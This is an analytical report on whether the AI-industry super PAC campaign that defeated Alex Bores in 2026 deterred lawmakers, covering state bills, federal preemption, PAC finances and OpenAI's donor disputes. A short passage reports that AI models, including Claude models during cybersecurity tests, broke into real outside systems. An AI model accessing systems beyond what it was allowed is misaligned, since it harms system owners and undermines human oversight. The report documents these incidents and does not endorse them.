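It is hard to tell from legislators' behavior between the June 23 primary and early December 2026 whether Bores's loss frightened them. Most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer and meet again in January, so few state legislators had a chance to introduce an AI bill in that period.

### State and local lawmakers

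Illinois is the clearest case of a state going ahead with AI regulation. In July, only weeks after Bores lost, its governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The law goes further on audits than New York's RAISE Act, whose sponsors had failed to keep outside audits in the bill.

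The timing weakens this evidence. The Illinois legislature's regular session is scheduled to end on May 31, so its members almost certainly voted on the bill before the primary, when they knew that Leading the Future was attacking Bores but not that he would lose. Their votes suggest that the attack alone did not stop them. Only the governor's signature came after the defeat, and a governor has much less to fear from an $8 million ad campaign than a junior legislator does.

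The Illinois audit bill became law even though the AI industry was also spending on state races. Jenkins reported that more than $20 million of AI money had gone into state-level races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. Illinois was one of the eight states that received most of it. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates who favor the industry. Leading the Future works mainly on congressional races, so state legislators probably had more reason to worry about Meta.

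In Bores's own city, the City Council scheduled a hearing on AI safety for October 5, where four AI companies, including OpenAI, were due to testify under oath (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Questioning companies in public is less risky for politicians than writing a law to regulate them, but frightened politicians don't usually do it.

Bores said Democratic leaders were telling candidates to avoid AI, but he named no one, so the claim is hard to check. It is consistent with Greg Casar's worry in July about nervous colleagues, and with an opinion article in Common Dreams that urged Democrats to "own this issue" instead of staying quiet after an OpenAI model had attacked another company's systems.

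If party leaders did give that advice, some candidates ignored it. Annie Andrews made the industry's support for her opponent a theme of her Senate campaign in South Carolina, one of the most competitive races of the year. But she talked about data centers, which a Democrat could attack while still following advice to avoid arguments over the safety of AI models.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could stop state AI laws by preempting them, even if legislators were not afraid to pass them. On June 4, almost three weeks before the primary, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

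The freeze would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would also write several existing federal AI programs into law.

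The draft would have required more of companies on audits than the RAISE Act does. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. All this happened before the vote in New York, so the result can't explain the Democrats' resistance to preemption.

Congress was still deadlocked on AI rules in early October, according to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of a Politico interview with Sam Altman. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was still arguing at the end of November that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The state laws still stood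 in early December.

If Congress passed a three-year freeze in 2027 without exempting Illinois's SB 315, the audits due to begin in 2028 could not start before 2030. State legislators planning bills for 2027 had to allow for that possibility, and some may have decided to wait for Congress. Outside observers could not tell that caution from fear of a super PAC.

### What the two networks did next

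Leading the Future does not seem to have run another large negative campaign over an AI bill in 2026. By October 26 the network had spent $7.4 million on all its general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of federal filings. It had spent more than that attacking Bores. In the summer primaries it supported allies, including Jay Feely in Arizona and Ty Masterson in Kansas. It spent $800,000 on Masterson, who won the Republican nomination for governor.

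Some of the network's money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says violates federal disclosure rules. But a super PAC has to report which candidate each ad supports or opposes, so a second $8 million attack would be difficult to hide, whatever companies the money passed through.

The anonymous source who told Politico in June that another such attack was unlikely was right, at least through November. That is good news for lawmakers who write AI bills, but it does not rule out another attack in 2028, and the network ended the election season with more than $20 million.

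It was putting its effort into rewards instead. By August it had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states, Jenkins reported, and it had pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida. The model by Dal Bó and colleagues would predict that a group moves from threats to rewards once officials fear it less. The New York result probably doesn't explain all of the change, because one of the network's strategists was already saying in April that it was proud to support state legislators.

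The campaign against Bores succeeded, but Sledge suggested that the New York race might have "forced the industry to step away from the limelight." The timing fits, but public anger about data centers was growing over the same months and could have had the same effect.

Public First's three super PACs came out of the primary nearly broke. At the end of June they had about $2.1 million between them, according to figures Axios took from their filings, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future. Carson said that week that he would welcome another fight like the one over Bores, but his super PACs could not have paid for one out of their own accounts.

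The nonprofit behind them had more money. It had given Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million that quarter, and it announced in June that it had raised $80 million in all. Jenkins reported that Anthropic's contributions had reached $40 million by August, twice the gift it announced in February. Anthropic says the money, like the first gift, cannot go toward elections, according to Sledge.

In July the nonprofit announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive of AI safety, an average of $1.25 million each. That was about a tenth of what the network had spent on Bores. Both networks were now spending smaller amounts on more candidates, many of them sitting politicians. An unknown state legislator with an AI bill was therefore less likely to face an attack like the one on Bores, but also had less reason to expect heavy spending in their defense.

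Both sides supported Donalds. Public First ran ads for him that cited his apparent opposition to preemption, while Leading the Future backed him even though it exists largely to get national rules in place of state ones. Despite a $5 million pledge from the industry, Donalds announced a federal bill to regulate data centers and signaled support for an AI bill of rights that had failed in Florida earlier in the year. He was the front-runner, however, and both sides may simply have wanted to be on good terms with the next governor.

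### OpenAI and Greg Brockman

Leading the Future also lost an expected $25 million donation, which would have paid for three more campaigns like the one against Bores. The group had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million in two equal parts, and it told The New York Times in February that the second part should arrive by the end of March. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the money never came.

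It is tempting to treat this as a consequence of the primary, but most of it happened first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| End of March | The Brockmans' second $25 million has not arrived |
| May | Brockman says in an interview that he disagrees with some of the group's spending decisions |
| June 1 | OpenAI publishes a statement distancing itself from the group |
| About June 11 | Brockman tells OpenAI staff that he has no plans to give more |
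| **June 23** | **Bores loses the primary** |
| July | OpenAI employees say they will pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which had supported Bores |
| Mid-September | Sam Altman backs a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development |
| September 30 | The New York Times reports Brockman's decision |
| October 5 | Politico publishes its interview with Altman |

OpenAI wrote in its June 1 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), that it had never given to a super PAC or a candidate and did not direct Leading the Future or see into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," it added. It also criticized advocacy groups that hide whom they represent. The statement does not mention Bores, but OpenAI published it while Leading the Future was spending heavily against him.

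The attack on Bores might have caused some of this, though his loss cannot have. In his message to staff, Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction" for them. Employees had criticized his donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and Leading the Future's New York campaign attracted more attention than any other it ran.

Accounts differ on why Brockman backed down. Carson credited pressure from Public First's super PACs, and Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credited the staff, drawing on internal messages. Lovely's account has the best evidence and fits the reason Brockman gave. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, suggested instead that the industry's richest donors held back because their money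 might hurt candidates more than it helped them. That may be true of some donors, but Brockman's message was about trouble inside OpenAI.

Brockman never announced his decision to stop giving to Leading the Future. For more than three months after he told his staff, legislators elsewhere had no way of knowing that the network had lost one of its largest donors. In the summer of 2026 they still had reason to believe that it could count on another $25 million, so the threat of its spending could still influence them.

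OpenAI had also begun shifting toward stronger safety rules before the primary, Politico reported that week. By October, its lobbyists were increasingly following Anthropic in backing new safety requirements at every level of government, according to ИноСМИ's translation. Altman also wanted rules holding companies responsible when their models carry out cyberattacks on their own.

He still described a significant gap between the two companies. OpenAI favors lighter rules. Altman thinks the world should accept some hacks, scams and misuse in exchange for wide access to AI, but not a serious loss of control over it. He called the alternative, in which one lab holds the technology and shares out the gains, "a completely unacceptable trade-off," Stanciuc reported. Anthropic answered that its proposed rules apply only to the most advanced models.

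In the same interview, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was talking about how the public sees AI, not about whether the campaign against Bores had succeeded, and he doubted that political spending would make people like AI any better. He thought the industry should deal with the problems that worry people and that many of its members badly misread the situation. Leading the Future could fail completely at making AI popular and still make legislators nervous, but Altman offered no opinion on that, at least in the translated text.

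### Who Decides

Bores stayed in AI politics. On September 15, he and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. Gioino reported that his loss had helped lead to the group, which had raised $10 million and aimed to raise $20 million more in 2027, ahead of the 2028 elections.

The plan is to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there. Bores wants to bring together groups that Democrats trust, help each develop its own position on AI, and then get them to agree on "a shared floor of an agenda." The model seems to be the coalition behind the RAISE Act, whose 55 member organizations had interests as different as AI policy and chatbots in schools.

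The choice of states matters because a legislator in a battleground state has the most to lose from an attack. Support from a local union or parents' group might help more there than ads from an out-of-state super PAC, and it would not expose the legislator to the charge of taking AI money. The $30 million budget is modest, though, at about $2.7 million per state over more than two years if spread evenly. Bores said he was not trying to outspend Leading the Future, though he wished he had the resources to. Who Decides can give a legislator who writes an AI bill allies and arguments, but it is not set up to counter $8 million of attack ads.

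Bores also told Gioino that he had heard from "seven major presidential candidates since my election" and from 16 members of Congress in the previous week. All were Democrats, though he said he would listen to anyone.

Presidential hopefuls called Bores even though he had lost over AI, which is some evidence that his loss did not scare politicians away from the subject. But he was promoting a new organization when he gave these numbers, and his count could not include politicians who were too frightened of the subject to call him. A private conversation also carries little risk. It would be stronger evidence if some of the 16 sponsored a safety bill.

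By his own account, the members of Congress got in touch after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, and were not responding to the New York race. The sixteen calls came in one week, twelve weeks after the primary, so they reflect the resignation more than Bores's 35% of the vote.

### What else changed after June

Coxon's resignation was one of several events that gave politicians new reasons to take up AI safety. The most alarming were break-ins by AI models. In October, Altman referred to one at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to other incidents involving government websites. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these cases.

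By September, it was much harder than before the summer for opponents of the RAISE Act to argue that its concern about AI systems carrying out cyberattacks without human oversight was speculative. These incidents were the kind of event the law was concerned about, and companies had disclosed several of them themselves, though none came close to the scale of harm in the law's definition of a catastrophe.

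In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff, Stanciuc reported. Legislators accused of wanting to hold back American AI could now cite both executives in their defense.

At the end of September, technology executives agreed with President Trump on safety commitments that they called "morally binding." Dayen dismissed the agreement as toothless because it is voluntary and covers only the companies' internal controls, with no role for government or the public. Altman called it a good start and said he would welcome something more. Legislators could take the agreement as an admission that the most advanced models need some control or, if they were looking for one, as a fairly good reason not to legislate.

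Democrats won control of Congress in November, Chow reported, and their majority takes over in January. They had already rejected the June draft on preemption. AI rules now had a real chance of passing, which gave ambitious Democrats a better reason to write a bill than the New York race did.

Most of these events made AI rules more attractive to politicians. Bores's loss may also have deterred them from supporting such rules, and what legislators did in these months reflects the combined effect.

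### Bills that never appear

When a legislator drops a bill out of fear, there is often no record of it, because the bill never got beyond a conversation with an aide. Counting the bills that are introduced can therefore be misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 state legislators introduced AI safety bills in 2026, and that the break-ins and resignations raise the number who would like to in 2027 to 60. If a quarter of those 60 give up because of what happened to Bores, the number introducing bills would still rise to 45, even though 15 had been deterred.

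| | 2026 | 2027 without fear | 2027 with fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators who would like to write a bill | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Drop it out of fear | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Bills introduced | 40 | 60 | 45 |

If 60 legislators had wanted to write an AI bill and the attack on Bores had stopped 15 of them, a reporter would see 45 bills. That would be five more than the year before, so the reporter could reasonably write that the attack had scared nobody. No public record shows how many legislators had wanted to write a bill.

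A small number of bills could also be misread. If only 30 appeared, legislators might be afraid, but they might also be waiting for Congress or think that the laws in California, New York and Illinois already cover the companies that matter.

Fear of an attack can change a bill without killing it. A worried legislator might leave out a ban on releasing dangerous models and propose only disclosure, and anyone counting bills would record that as a sign of courage. Campaign Legal Center also points out that a super PAC's presence or absence can decide who is able to mount a viable campaign, so some people who would have sponsored bills may never run for office.

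Leading the Future may have held back after June because it had given up on intimidation, or because its threat was working and it saw no need for more. The November results make the second explanation less likely. White argued that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the PACs' losses had significantly reduced it. Leading the Future had never looked as dominant as Fairshake did after 2024, so lawmakers probably feared it less to begin with.

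Once the 2027 sessions begin, researchers could learn more by following the legislators who sponsored AI safety bills before June 2026 than by counting bills. They could check whether sponsors in competitive seats dropped the subject more often than those in safe ones. Fear of losing should affect the first group more, while the break-ins and the prospect of preemption should affect both about equally. Researchers could also look at requests for drafts. Nevada and Montana, whose legislatures both meet in 2027, publish lists of the bills that members have asked staff to draft, including some that members never introduce. If an AI safety bill appeared on one of those lists and then vanished, a reporter could at least ask the member who requested it why.
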